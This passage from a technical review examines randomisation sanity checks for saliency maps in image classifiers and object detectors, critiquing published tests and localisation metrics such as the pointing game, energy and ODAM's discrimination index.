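| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 | 2 | −3 | 4 | −5 |
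| Random weights | −1 | −2 | 3 | −4 | −5 |

The signed maps have a rank correlation of 0, but their absolute values have a rank correlation of 1. Random weights also change the gradient's size, so real maps agree less closely, but black pixels always get zero and dark pixels tend to get small values. The effect is especially strong on MNIST because its pictures are mostly black. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the image and replaced the gradient with random numbers, the image's structure still dominated the product of the two.

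Sundararajan and Taly objected that the published failures depended on taking absolute values. According to later work by Binder and Weber, Sundararajan and Taly showed that integrated gradients passes cascading randomisation if the maps keep their signs. The signed correlations of Adebayo and colleagues are consistent with this. Whether the failure matters then depends on whether the user sees the signs. A heat map in a single colour shows only absolute values, which makes the map of an untrained network hard to tell from that of a trained one.

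Outlines can also appear in a gradient map that hasn't been multiplied by the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum over all positions. Each pixel's gradient is a sum of up to nine filter weights, one for each neighbouring position where the filter's response was positive. In an evenly coloured area, the pattern of responses is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes, so the gradient changes too and the edge is visible in the map.

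### Does the choice of pictures decide the outcome?

An MNIST picture contains one digit on a black background. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a network with random weights may respond to the digit too, since there is nothing else in the picture. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps from the two networks are then not evidence for or against the saliency method. They suspect that ImageNet has a weaker version of this problem, because most of its pictures show one centred object.

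They express the objection in causal terms. A task $T$, meaning a combination of pictures and labels, determines both the trained model $M_t$ and the pictures $x$ on which someone compares it with a random model $M'$. The task is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can distort the comparison. To measure the effect of training on a map $S$, one has to take the task into account:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

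In their first experiment, they delete half of the digit in half of the MNIST pictures and train a network to recognise which pictures are incomplete. For a complete digit, this network's guided backpropagation map differs clearly from a random network's.

They give the ordinary MNIST task and the new one equal weight. Since only half of the pictures in the new task are complete, a complete digit comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3 and from the new one with probability 1/3. If the maps are identical on the ordinary task and differ by $D$ on the new one, then $\Lambda=D/3$, and the method passes even though it fails on the ordinary task.

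Yona and Greenfeld add a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each image of a digit, and train one network to classify the digit and another to classify what was added. Both networks reach 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlights the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both maps look different from a random network's map.

They also place two small photographs side by side in random order. One comes from a group of five categories that includes espresso, and the other from a second group that includes baboons. The correct label is always the category of the photograph from the first group. They fine-tune ResNet18, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, until it is right about 77% of the time. In their example, the fine-tuned model's guided backpropagation map highlights only the espresso, while the maps of the original ResNet18 and of one with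 random weights also highlight the baboon.

These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. But the original failures remain, because on an ordinary digit the maps of the trained and random networks are still almost the same. Whatever the reason for the similarity, nobody could use these maps to tell the networks apart. Yona and Greenfeld also rely on example maps, although the sanity checks were meant to replace judging maps by eye.

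The results fit the earlier analysis of trained networks, where guided backpropagation recovers the parts of the image that the learned filters respond to. If a network has learned to ignore baboons, its map will omit them. But each test compares two networks, whereas an object-specific map has to differ between two outputs of one network. The fine-tuned ResNet18 could have the same guided backpropagation map for "espresso" and "banana" and still pass the test.

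Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model. They conclude that the tests may be too weak to choose between methods, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass them on suitable tasks.

### Noise can look like sensitivity

Developers of new methods soon cited the weight test in their favour. For example, *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) multiplies gradients and activations position by position, like ODAM without the blurring, but for a classifier. It first averages both over enlarged copies of the picture to get a sharper map. On a ResNet, the map breaks up as soon as the output layer has random weights, and Jalwana and colleagues conclude that the method "easily passes the sanity checks".

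A map that changes quickly when the weights are randomised has not been shown to be faithful. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the covariance of two patches cannot be negative, maps with zero covariance minimise the expected absolute value of SSIM. Pure noise therefore gets the best possible SSIM score in the weight test. Rank correlation has the same weakness. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues already implied this, because noise scored almost exactly zero on every measure.

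For instance, suppose that a method always draws the same outline, whatever the weights, and adds fresh noise for each network. Let the outline have variance 1 and the noise variance $s^2$. If the means are equal and the constants negligible, the covariance of two maps is 1, each has variance $1+s^2$, and

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\cdot1}{2(1+s^2)}=\frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

The score is 1 without noise, and the method fails. Adding noise with a variance of 9 lowers the score to 0.1, which makes the method appear highly sensitive to the weights, although the rest of the map does not depend on them.

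Gradients in deep ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise. Binder and colleagues believe this partly explains why two tests of saliency maps disagree. On three ImageNet classifiers, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than ordinary gradient methods under cascading randomisation. The same methods did clearly better than ordinary gradient methods when the researchers blurred the 30 highest-ranked regions in each map and measured how far the classifier's score fell.

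This disagreement does not show that the weight test is at fault. Blurring an evenly coloured region changes almost nothing, while blurring an edge or a texture can confuse a classifier. A method that mostly highlights edges and textures could therefore do well in the blurring test for reasons unrelated to the class. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test is imperfect, since it produces somewhat implausible images and the results depend on how the images are altered. They prefer it because it tests the trained network without changing it.

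### What remains when the last layers are random

Binder and colleagues also object to starting at the output. After the first steps of cascading randomisation, the early layers still have their learned weights, so one can write the network as

$$f(x)=g(\phi(x),\theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ is the unchanged part and $\theta_R$ stands for the random weights of the rest. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $f$ cannot respond to it either, whatever $\theta_R$ is. A faithful map has to give such a pixel a value near zero both before and after randomisation, and this alone makes the two maps similar.

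They illustrate this with the classifier VGG-16, keeping its early layers and randomising everything after layer 12. Across five different draws of the weights, relevance propagation maps kept marking the outline of a fish and the fingers of the person holding it, while the grass and the surface of a lake stayed dark.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider two groups of activations entering a neuron, where every activation in the strong group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the weak group, and all have random normal weights with mean zero. They use the Cauchy distribution with scale $\sqrt{n_{\text{weak}}/n_{\text{strong}}}$ to bound the chance that the weak group contributes more than the strong one. If the groups have the same number of activations and $K=10$, the bound is about 3%, given that the strong group's contribution is positive.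 With a hundred times as many weak activations, it rises to 25%. A bright region in a feature map will therefore usually keep its influence on a random output, unless the weak activations vastly outnumber it.

Residual networks preserve even more, because their skip connections carry activations past the randomised layers. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34 at a time and found that the scores of all 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. Since the network had changed only a little, a map that changed completely would misrepresent it.

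This defence makes saliency maps less useful for explaining a particular class. Suppose a map marks the fish whether the output layer has learned or random weights. The map may be faithful in both cases, but it mainly shows where the network's features are strong, so it is weak evidence that the learned score for "tench", the species in the picture, depended on the fish in any special way.

Binder and colleagues do not dispute the principle that a change in the model should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a method's maps at all, not to rank methods that pass by how much their maps change.

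### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, examine them in more detail. Their smooth version of the test deals with noise. It adds small random disturbances to the image, computes a map for each of $N$ copies, and averages these maps before comparing the two networks:

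$$\rho\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i,\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat e_{l,i}\right)$$

In the earlier example with a noise variance of 9, averaging 50 copies would reduce the variance to 0.18 if the noise were independent between copies. The score would then rise from 0.1 to 0.85 and show that the method fails the test. The smooth version also randomises the network from the input upwards, so the learned early features disappear first.

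Hedström and colleagues tested averaging with seven methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Averaging 50 copies strongly increased the SSIM of gradient-based methods and hardly affected guided backpropagation. Using more copies made little further difference. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had therefore favoured gradient methods, as Binder and colleagues predicted, but the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

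Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image is itself a saliency method, SmoothGrad, which ODSmoothGrad adapts to detectors. The smooth test of the plain gradient is therefore in effect an ordinary test of SmoothGrad, and its result may not apply to unsmoothed maps.

The efficient version does without similarity scores. Hedström and colleagues sort the values of a map into $B$ bins, compute the share $p_i$ of pixels in each, and use the entropy of these shares as a measure of the map's complexity:

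$$\xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i, \qquad q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

They expect a faithful map to become more complex when the whole network is randomised, which makes $q$ positive. If 90% of a map's pixels lie in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is 0.33. If randomisation spreads the pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and $q$ is about 3.3. A method that always returns noise produces maps with about the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it no longer scores well.

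The histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If randomisation moved a bright spot from one person to another without changing its values, $q$ would be zero and the map would seem unchanged. Tests of object-specific maps need to detect this kind of change, so entropy can supplement a comparison of positions but not replace it.

### The test in a crop study

Researchers in other fields still use the original version of the test, which randomises layers starting from the output. In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) applied it to MobileNetV2, a small classifier they had trained to recognise crop diseases with over 99% accuracy. They compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad (using absolute gradients) on 40 pictures of apple leaves. The table gives the average rank correlation with the original map, and each row adds layers to those already randomised.

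| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block (18) | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And blocks 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| And blocks 10 to 13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| And blocks 6 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. The first two rows show that the map depends little on the classifier layer, but the third row doesn't fit their explanation well. The correlation dropped to 0.32 once blocks 14 to 17 were random, even though the image structure hadn't changed. The learned features in these blocks may have shaped the map, as Binder and colleagues would expect, but noisier gradients could also have lowered the correlation.

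The Grad-CAM map changes immediately because MobileNetV2 averages each feature map and passes the averages to a single linear layer. Grad-CAM's channel weights are therefore proportional to that layer's weights for the class, and randomising the layer replaces all of them. The remaining correlation of 0.39 can come from the feature maps, which have not changed at that point.

In the same study, Saini and Manikandan trained networks on data split between five simulated farms and compared their maps with those of the original network on 380 pictures. All of these networks were at least 97% accurate. Their Grad-CAM maps correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.76, and their SmoothGrad maps at 0.61 to 0.67. Overwriting the classifier layer therefore left SmoothGrad's maps closer to the original (0.75) than training another accurate network did. This comparison is rough because the two sets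 of pictures differ, but it supports the view that SmoothGrad maps are insensitive to the classifier layer.

The result also affects how to interpret the study's localisation scores. SmoothGrad's brightest pixel fell on diseased tissue in 62% of the pictures, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM. Diseased spots differ from healthy leaf in colour and texture, so, as Saini and Manikandan themselves warn, a method that responds to such contrasts would find them even if the model had not learned to recognise the disease.

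### What a careful test includes

The tester should keep the image and the class fixed, and randomise the network either from the input upwards or all at once. Randomising from the output downwards is still informative if the report also states how much the network's scores changed at each step. If the scores barely changed, similar maps don't indicate that the saliency method failed. The tester should repeat the whole procedure with several draws of random weights, since a single draw can be unusual.

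The maps should keep their signs if the signs mean something. Software often rescales each map by its smallest and largest values, which lets a single extreme pixel determine the scale of all the others. Binder and colleagues divide by the root mean square instead:

$$\tilde e_i=\frac{e_i}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

If users will see only absolute values, the tester should also report results for absolute values. If users will see smoothed maps, the tester should report results with and without smoothing to show how much noise contributed to a low score.

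A similarity of 0.4 is hard to interpret without reference values. The similarity between the maps of two unrelated images gives a floor, which can be well above zero if the maps are smooth or objects are usually in the centre. Comparison with the maps of a second network, trained in the same way from a different random start, gives a ceiling. The ceiling is even more important for the label test, because even two networks trained on the same true labels produce somewhat different maps.

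It helps to also test a method known to ignore the model, such as an edge detector, with and without added noise. If the noisy edge detector passes, the test cannot distinguish noise from sensitivity to the weights. Some images should contain several objects of which only one determines the label, as in Yona and Greenfeld's experiments, because a map that merely outlines everything will then look different from a correct one.

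## Randomising weights and labels in object detectors

In a classifier, the "tench" score comes from the same output neuron before and after a tester randomises the weights, so both saliency maps can explain the same score. A detection is a box that remains after confidence thresholding and non-maximum suppression, and a detector with random weights will usually produce a different box or none. The tester then has to decide what the second map should explain, and this decision can determine the result of the test.

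### Keeping the target when the detection disappears

One solution is to trace the box back to the output that produced it and explain that output in both networks. In *DExT*, Padmanabhan and colleagues did this while following an SSD detector through training. The network gave no final detections in early epochs, so they took the output box behind the trained network's detection and explained the same neurons at every stage. This works because SSD's reference boxes don't depend on the weights, so a given output always corresponds to the same part of the image.

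The alternative is to explain whatever the random network detects. The resulting map will probably differ from the original, but mainly because it explains a different box.

Whether the tester keeps the same output after randomising the weights or switches to the random network's own detection can change the similarity score from almost 1 to about 0. For example, a RetinaNet output on an 80 by 80 grid can depend only on a block of 11 by 11 cells. Suppose that the trained and random maps are positive throughout the block and zero elsewhere, and that their values inside the block are unrelated. If the tester keeps the output, the rank correlation over the whole grid is 0.9999, because both maps rank the same 121 cells above the same 6,279 zeros. If the tester switches to a detection whose block doesn't overlap the first, the correlation is −0.02. The same method would seem completely insensitive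 to the weights in the first test and highly sensitive in the second. Keeping the output and comparing only the cells inside the block gives a correlation of about 0, which is correct because the maps have only their location in common.

Other architectures need more care. In a two-stage detector, the tester must also keep the proposed rectangle, since a randomised region proposal network would propose different ones. In DETR, the object queries are learned vectors, so randomising them removes whatever tied each query to a part of the image. The label randomisation test is harder still because it compares two separately trained networks. Query 17 may specialise in a different area in each network, so the tester would have to match queries by the boxes they predict.

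The maps in *DExT* suggest that the amount of change also depends on the object. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to an SSD detector trained to find marine debris. The map for a chain was scattered at first and gradually concentrated on the chain, while the map for a small hook changed much less. They conclude that the effect of training on the maps varies by class. However, the hook may have been the strongest pattern near that output, in which case guided backpropagation would have highlighted it even with random weights.

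### Three detectors, four methods and fifteen images

The same researchers ran a fuller test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They used the same detectors as in *DExT* (Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0), all trained on COCO, and the same saliency methods (guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad). They randomised the weights from the output layer downwards and showed the maps at steps of 25%, for both the class score and the box coordinates. They do not say how they kept the target fixed, but they may have used the same method as in *DExT*.

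They measured the similarity of the class-score maps with SSIM, averaged over 15 randomly chosen COCO images. They also judged the maps by eye, using six criteria for the map of the fully randomised detector:

| Feature of the map with random weights | Points if present | Points if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the output of an edge detector | −1 | +1 |
| Highlights only the object being explained | −1 | +1 |
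| Highlights more than one object | +1 | −1 |
| Has a different texture from the trained detector's map | +1 | −1 |
| Contains artefacts, such as a checkerboard | −1 | +1 |
| Has a different range of values from the trained detector's map | +1 | −1 |

A combination of detector and method gets one extra point if it meets at least one criterion. The highest possible score is therefore 7, and each criterion it fails costs two points. The scores describe what the majority of 15 detections showed:

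| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 7 | 5 | 5 |

A score of 7 means that the maps met all six criteria, 5 that they failed one, and 1 that they failed three.

In one example, the trained detectors' maps marked a person's hands, eyes and face. With all weights random, EfficientDet-D0's map was pure noise. SSD's map still traced sharp edges, but it also highlighted things other than the person. With 75% of the weights random, parts of the person were still visible in EfficientDet-D0's maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, but they were much fainter. This is not necessarily a fault in the method, because the early layers were still trained.

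### What the visual scores can show

Padmanabhan and colleagues treat a combination as passing if it meets a single criterion. This standard is so low that an ordinary edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, can pass. On a picture with several objects and no artefacts, it loses three points for looking like an edge detector and for keeping the same texture and range of values. It gains three for highlighting more than the target object, highlighting several objects, and being free of artefacts. These cancel out, and the extra point brings the total to 1, the same score as guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN.

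Two of the criteria can also penalise a correct map. If the tester keeps the output fixed, the architecture may confine the gradient to the area around the original object even when the weights are random. A map that shows this accurately loses points for highlighting only that object and for not highlighting others.

With only 15 detections, the majority is uncertain. If 11 of the 15 maps show a certain feature, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency runs from about 48% to 89%, which includes values below one half. A different sample could therefore reverse the judgement on that criterion and move the score by two points. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the scoring as subjective and explain that long computation times limited the number of images.

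### Did Faster R-CNN fail?

The paper is inconsistent about the results of the weight randomisation test. Its discussion of the results says that all the methods pass, but the captions say that Faster R-CNN fails for the class score and all four box coordinates, and the conclusion adds that SSD's maps are insensitive to the weights. The claim that all the methods pass may come from the lenient rule for passing, which even the lowest score in the table meets. The other claims seem to be based on how much the maps visibly changed.

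The case against Faster R-CNN depends largely on a checkerboard pattern that remained when the weights were random. Strided filters are one common cause of such patterns. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once, so the pixels covered twice tend to get larger gradients whatever the weights are.

The checkerboard also raised SSIM for guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN. Padmanabhan and colleagues noticed that the centre of the pattern moved across the image while the score stayed high. This follows from the way SSIM compares small patches. If a row of pixels has the values (1, 0, 1, 0) in one map and (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) in the other, both factors of SSIM are 0.8 and the score is 0.64, even though the second map is half as bright. If the pattern stays aligned with the pixels, much of the map can change in brightness without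 bringing SSIM close to zero.

The maps depended on the weights to some extent, since their centre moved. A better test would blur both maps enough to remove the checkerboard, then compare where they are bright. The current result is a good reason not to judge these maps by eye, but it is weak evidence that they contain nothing the detector learned.

### Does the detector matter more than the method?

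The paper's main claim is that the detector influences the outcome more than the saliency method does, and the scores appear to support this. The average score is 7 for EfficientDet-D0, 5 for SSD and 3 for Faster R-CNN, while the methods' averages range only from 4.3 to 5.7. In an analysis of variance, the detector accounts for two thirds of the variation in the twelve scores and the method for one ninth. The rest comes from particular combinations of detector and method, mainly guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN.

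But guided backpropagation is not the same method on every detector. It differs from the ordinary gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, and Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that EfficientDet-D0 has none. On that detector it is just the ordinary gradient, which also passed the weight test in classifiers, so the score of 7 is not evidence for guided backpropagation. Ordinary gradients also tend to become noisy when the weights are random, which raises their score on the texture criterion.

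Integrated gradients allows a fairer comparison because its formula doesn't depend on the type of activation. Its scores are 7, 5 and 5, so the detectors differ by at most one criterion. SmoothGrad didn't change any score, which leaves only two distinct methods and three detectors. The detectors also have different backbones, and Faster R-CNN came from a different software package, so we can't tell from the study which of these differences mattered.

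The paper's more modest recommendation, to test each combination of detector and method separately, is well supported. We cannot infer from guided backpropagation's failure in a classifier how a calculation of the same name will behave in EfficientDet-D0. Padmanabhan and colleagues also caution that they tested too few methods to call a detector unexplainable.

### Shuffled labels on sonar images

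The label randomisation test compared two SSD detectors with a VGG16 backbone, using sonar images of marine debris because training on COCO would have taken too long. The detector trained on correct labels reached an average precision of 91.7%. The other was trained with randomised class labels and noise added to the coordinates of the labelled boxes, until it reached 80% on its own training images.

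The maps of the two detectors differed in intensity and texture. The correct-label detector's maps had sharp features, while the random-label detector's maps looked smoother. The map for a chain changed substantially under integrated gradients with SmoothGrad. For a drink carton, the random-label detector's map showed patches where the other map showed a sharper carton. For the remaining detections, only the intensity and texture changed. They conclude that none of the methods fails the test on this detector, and suggest running the test separately for each class.

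This evidence is weaker than it may seem. In the published examples, the largest values in the two detectors' maps differ by more than ten orders of magnitude. The gradients in one network had apparently almost vanished, which could happen for reasons unrelated to what it had learned about the objects. A user who sees each map rescaled to the same colours wouldn't notice this difference. A change in texture is also hard to interpret, because the study had no second detector trained on correct labels for comparison.

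The boxes were altered along with the labels, so the test also can't separate the effect of wrong categories from that of wrong positions. According to the paper's conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passes both randomisation tests, but the label test did not include that model.

### Tests of ODAM and G-CAME

ODAM and G-CAME work on feature maps instead of pixels. Their papers also test the methods with random weights, but judge the results only by eye.

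Zhao and Chan compared the "person" predictions and ODAM maps of a trained and an untrained detector. The untrained detector's predictions were entirely wrong, and its maps were correspondingly wrong. They conclude that ODAM follows the predicted object and depends on the model's parameters.

The comparison supports the first part of this conclusion much better than the second, because the target changed together with the weights. An edge detector's output cropped to the predicted box would change in the same way and also pass. A test of ODAM itself would keep the output position fixed and compare the patterns inside the area that can affect this output. The result could still favour ODAM, because its maps multiply gradients by activations, and both change when the weights do.

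To test G-CAME, Nguyen and colleagues randomised five convolutional layers of the one-stage detector YOLOX-l, both cumulatively from the top and one at a time. They left out the layers of the branch that predicts the boxes, so the detector still predicts the same boxes as long as only the classification branch is random. This makes it easier to keep the same target. Once the randomisation reaches the layers that both branches share, the boxes can change too, and Nguyen and colleagues do not explain how they identified the target object after that. They present example maps and conclude that G-CAME is sensitive to the parameters.

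G-CAME's Gaussian mask complicates this conclusion. If the tester keeps the output, the mask stays centred on the same cell whatever the weights are, but its width can change because it depends on the logarithm of the average gradient. If random weights raise that average from 0.001 to 0.01, the mask becomes a third narrower. The map would then look different even if the activations under the mask hadn't changed. A convincing test would keep the mask fixed and check whether the rest of the calculation responds to the weights.

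These results don't carry over to SSGrad-CAM++. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad credit this method with better spatial accuracy than Grad-CAM and SSGrad-CAM. Part of that accuracy comes from the formula's space map, which stays zero outside the cells that the output can depend on, even with random weights. A test of SSGrad-CAM++ should therefore report separately how much the space map and the channel weights change.

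### Random weights in a transformer detector

Beemelmanns and colleagues ran the weight randomisation test on SpatialDETR, the detector for six car cameras, with maps made from the largest attention weight across layers and heads. When they randomised the whole network, the maps looked meaningless. When they loaded a trained backbone and randomised only the transformer decoder, the maps were very noisy but still highlighted parts of some relevant objects. Beemelmanns and colleagues take these results to mean that the maps depend on the decoder and not only on the backbone.

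The remaining highlights may come from strong features in the trained backbone. Suppose a random attention head gives 299 image positions scores of 1 or −1 before the softmax, in roughly equal numbers. One more position, with features four times as strong, might get 4 or −4. At 4, it receives about 11% of the attention, while the others average 0.3%. At −4, it receives almost none. Across many random heads, some will give it a high score by chance, and the maximum rule keeps the largest value, so an object can remain bright even though the decoder has learned nothing about it.

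The choice of queries may also have affected the comparison. With random weights, different queries may pass the detection threshold, or none may, so the summed map can change even if each query's attention does not. Beemelmanns and colleagues do not say which queries they used for the random network. Using the same queries for both networks would remove this problem, provided that the tester also keeps the queries' learned starting vectors.

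Randomising the network in smaller steps would give more evidence on the dispute between attention and gradients. Randomising only the layers that turn a query's final vector into class scores leaves the query's raw attention map unchanged, because the detector computes the attention weights earlier, although the class score may be completely different. A map that multiplies attention by the gradient of the class score would normally change. Randomising the entire decoder at once hides this difference because it also changes the attention weights.

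## Changing the target: does the map follow the class and the object?

Randomisation tests change the model and try to keep the target the same. A tester can instead keep the image and the trained weights, explain another class or object, and measure how much the map changes. An object-specific map must pass this test too, because a method's maps can change with the weights and still be identical for every detection in an image, as Eigen-CAM's are.

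### Two classes in one picture

Selvaraju and colleagues called Grad-CAM "class-discriminative" and used human studies to support the same claim for Guided Grad-CAM. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) measured class sensitivity without human viewers. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, they computed two maps for the classifier VGG-16, using the classes the network ranked most and least likely (in one picture, a corgi and a black widow spider). They then measured the rank correlation between the two maps. They expect the spider's map to be uninformative because the spider isn't in the picture, so the ideal correlation is about zero.

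Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map for both classes, with a correlation close to 1 at every layer. So did excitation backpropagation, which passes relevance back like the $z^+$ rule, as expected from the convergence theorem. For Grad-CAM and other methods that sum signed values over channels, the correlations were negative. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned opposite relationships for the two classes.

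Suppose that at one position, the products of gradient and activation in two channels are 3 and −1 for one class, and −3 and 1 for its opposite. A map built from the sum of the products would give the position 2 for the first class and −2 for the second. A map built from the length of the vector of products would give it about 3.2 for both. Rebuffi and colleagues' method, NormGrad, uses lengths, and they acknowledge that it is less class-selective than other methods.

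A correlation of zero is a questionable ideal, though. If two scores are exact opposites, correct signed maps have a correlation of −1, while maps of pure noise have a correlation of about zero. A correlation near 1 is more informative, because such similar maps can't show why the network preferred one class to the other.

Rebuffi and colleagues also propose taking one small training step towards the chosen class before computing the map. This brought the correlation closer to zero for nearly all methods. But the new map comes from a slightly altered network, so its better score is little evidence about the original map.

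### Another class, another side, another object

A detector has more targets to switch between, and its architecture alone changes the map more for some switches than for others. In RetinaNet, all 80 class scores of an anchor depend on the same block of cells, so locality cannot make their maps differ. Switching to another object shifts the block, which moves the map even if the weights are random. A map that changes with the class at a fixed position is therefore better evidence that it reflects the trained weights than a map that moves with the object.

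Zhao and Chan give examples of the map changing with the class. In one, their detector labelled a piece of furniture both "bed" and, wrongly, "bench". ODAM's map for "bed" highlighted the cushion, and its map for "bench" highlighted the long metal frame at the end of the bed. We would hope for this kind of change, but a few chosen examples can't show how often it happens.

Gwon and Howell tested whether the map follows when the target changes from one side of a box to another. They divided each object's human-drawn outline into thirds and turned each saliency map into a mask of its brightest pixels. They measured how much of the mask for the left side fell in the left third and how much in the middle third, and did the same for the other sides. For both RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, they report considerable overlap with the expected third.

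Comparing each mask with the middle third is too easy a test. A map that highlighted both ends of the object for every side of the box would put half of its mask in the left third and none in the middle, so it would appear to pass. DETR's decoder attention comes close to this: Zhao and Chan found that it marked all the extremities of a zebra, while ODAM's map for the right side of the box marked the zebra's right-hand parts. Comparing each mask with the opposite third would reveal when a map highlights both ends.

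### Measuring where a map is bright

Tests that switch between objects usually check each map against a human-drawn box or outline of its own object, rather than comparing two maps directly. If the map is on the right object for every target, it must have moved when the target changed.

The pointing game counts the share of maps whose highest point $\hat x$ lies inside the object. The other measures use the whole map. Let $S_x$ be its value at pixel $x$, $B$ the target's box, $O$ the area covered by the other objects' boxes, and $h$ and $w$ the height and width of $B$. Energy $E$ (the energy-based pointing game), Zhao and Chan's object discrimination index $D$ and compactness $C$ are then

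$$E=\frac{\sum_{x\in B}S_x}{\sum_x S_x}, \qquad D=\frac{\sum_{x\in O}S_x}{\sum_{x\in B\cup O}S_x}, \qquad C=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_x S_x\,\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\frac14(h^2+w^2)\sum_x S_x}}$$

A better map has higher energy, a lower discrimination index (less leakage to other objects), and lower compactness (less spread around its peak).

In a row of six cells with the values (0, 4, 2, 0, 2, 2), the target's box covers cells 2 and 3, and a neighbour's box covers cell 5. The peak is in cell 2, which is a hit. The energy is 6/10, or 60%. The discrimination index ignores the background in cell 6, so it is 2/8, or 25%. The average squared distance from the peak, weighted by brightness, is 5.2. Dividing by (1 + 4)/4 and taking the square root gives a compactness of 2.04.

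Simple rescaling changes these scores. Squaring every value gives (0, 16, 4, 0, 4, 4), which keeps the cells in the same order, but the energy rises to 71% and the discrimination index falls to 17%. Adding 1 to every original value lowers the energy to 50%. Two methods can therefore rank the pixels in the same order and still get quite different energy scores.

The scores also need a baseline. Rebuffi and colleagues report that always pointing at the centre of a PASCAL VOC photograph hits the object 69.6% of the time, and 42.4% of the time on difficult photographs, where the object is small and another class is present. Grad-CAM did worse than this baseline at most layers of ResNet-50. It gives every position the same channel weights, so if the features of an early layer respond to dogs and cats alike, the map can't separate them.

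For object detectors, a single bright dot in the middle of the predicted box is an even stronger trivial baseline. If the predicted box overlaps the human-drawn box with an IoU above 0.9, the dot always falls inside the human-drawn box. It then scores 100% on the pointing game and on energy, and a perfect 0 on compactness, although it contains no information about what the detector used.

### ODAM on COCO and CrowdHuman

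Zhao and Chan computed these scores for FCOS, using the output of its feature pyramid and only detections with an IoU above 0.9.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, pointing game (box) | 26.7% | 82.6% | 91.9% |
| COCO, energy (box) | 20.7% | 17.4% | 73.1% |
| COCO, energy (outline) | 15.0% | 12.0% | 57.1% |
| COCO, compactness | 4.34 | 5.17 | 1.36 |
| COCO, discrimination index (box) | 77.0% | 71.0% | 34.8% |
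| COCO, discrimination index (outline) | 72.7% | 66.3% | 19.5% |
| CrowdHuman, pointing game (box) | 15.7% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| CrowdHuman, energy (box) | 9.7% | 1.7% | 79.5% |
| CrowdHuman, compactness | 3.99 | 3.53 | 1.04 |
| CrowdHuman, discrimination index (box) | 91.4% | 95.3% | 56.9% |

ODAM is clearly better than Grad-CAM at singling out an object. Its lead over D-RISE on COCO is harder to interpret, because D-RISE's peak was usually in the right place. D-RISE adds up random masks with weights that are never negative, which leaves some brightness across the whole map. If an object covers 10% of the picture, and the map's brightness is 1 on the object and 0.5 everywhere else, only 18% of the map's energy falls on the object.

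Zhao and Chan also measured the IoU between each object's outline and the part of the map above a threshold. ODAM's best IoU was 0.42, at a threshold of 0.1. D-RISE's was 0.25, at a threshold of 0.7, which removes most of the glow. Their averages over all thresholds were nearly equal (0.163 for ODAM and 0.157 for D-RISE). This measure compares the map with a human-drawn outline, so it measures location too, although Zhao and Chan list it under faithfulness.

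On CrowdHuman, ODAM's maps have 79.5% of their brightness inside the right box, but a discrimination index of 56.9%. Both can be true because the boxes overlap, and the index counts brightness in the overlap as leakage. If the averages can be combined, at least 36% of the brightness lies in both the target's box and someone else's. CrowdHuman's boxes also cover the whole person, including parts hidden behind others. Much of the apparent leakage may therefore be on the right person.

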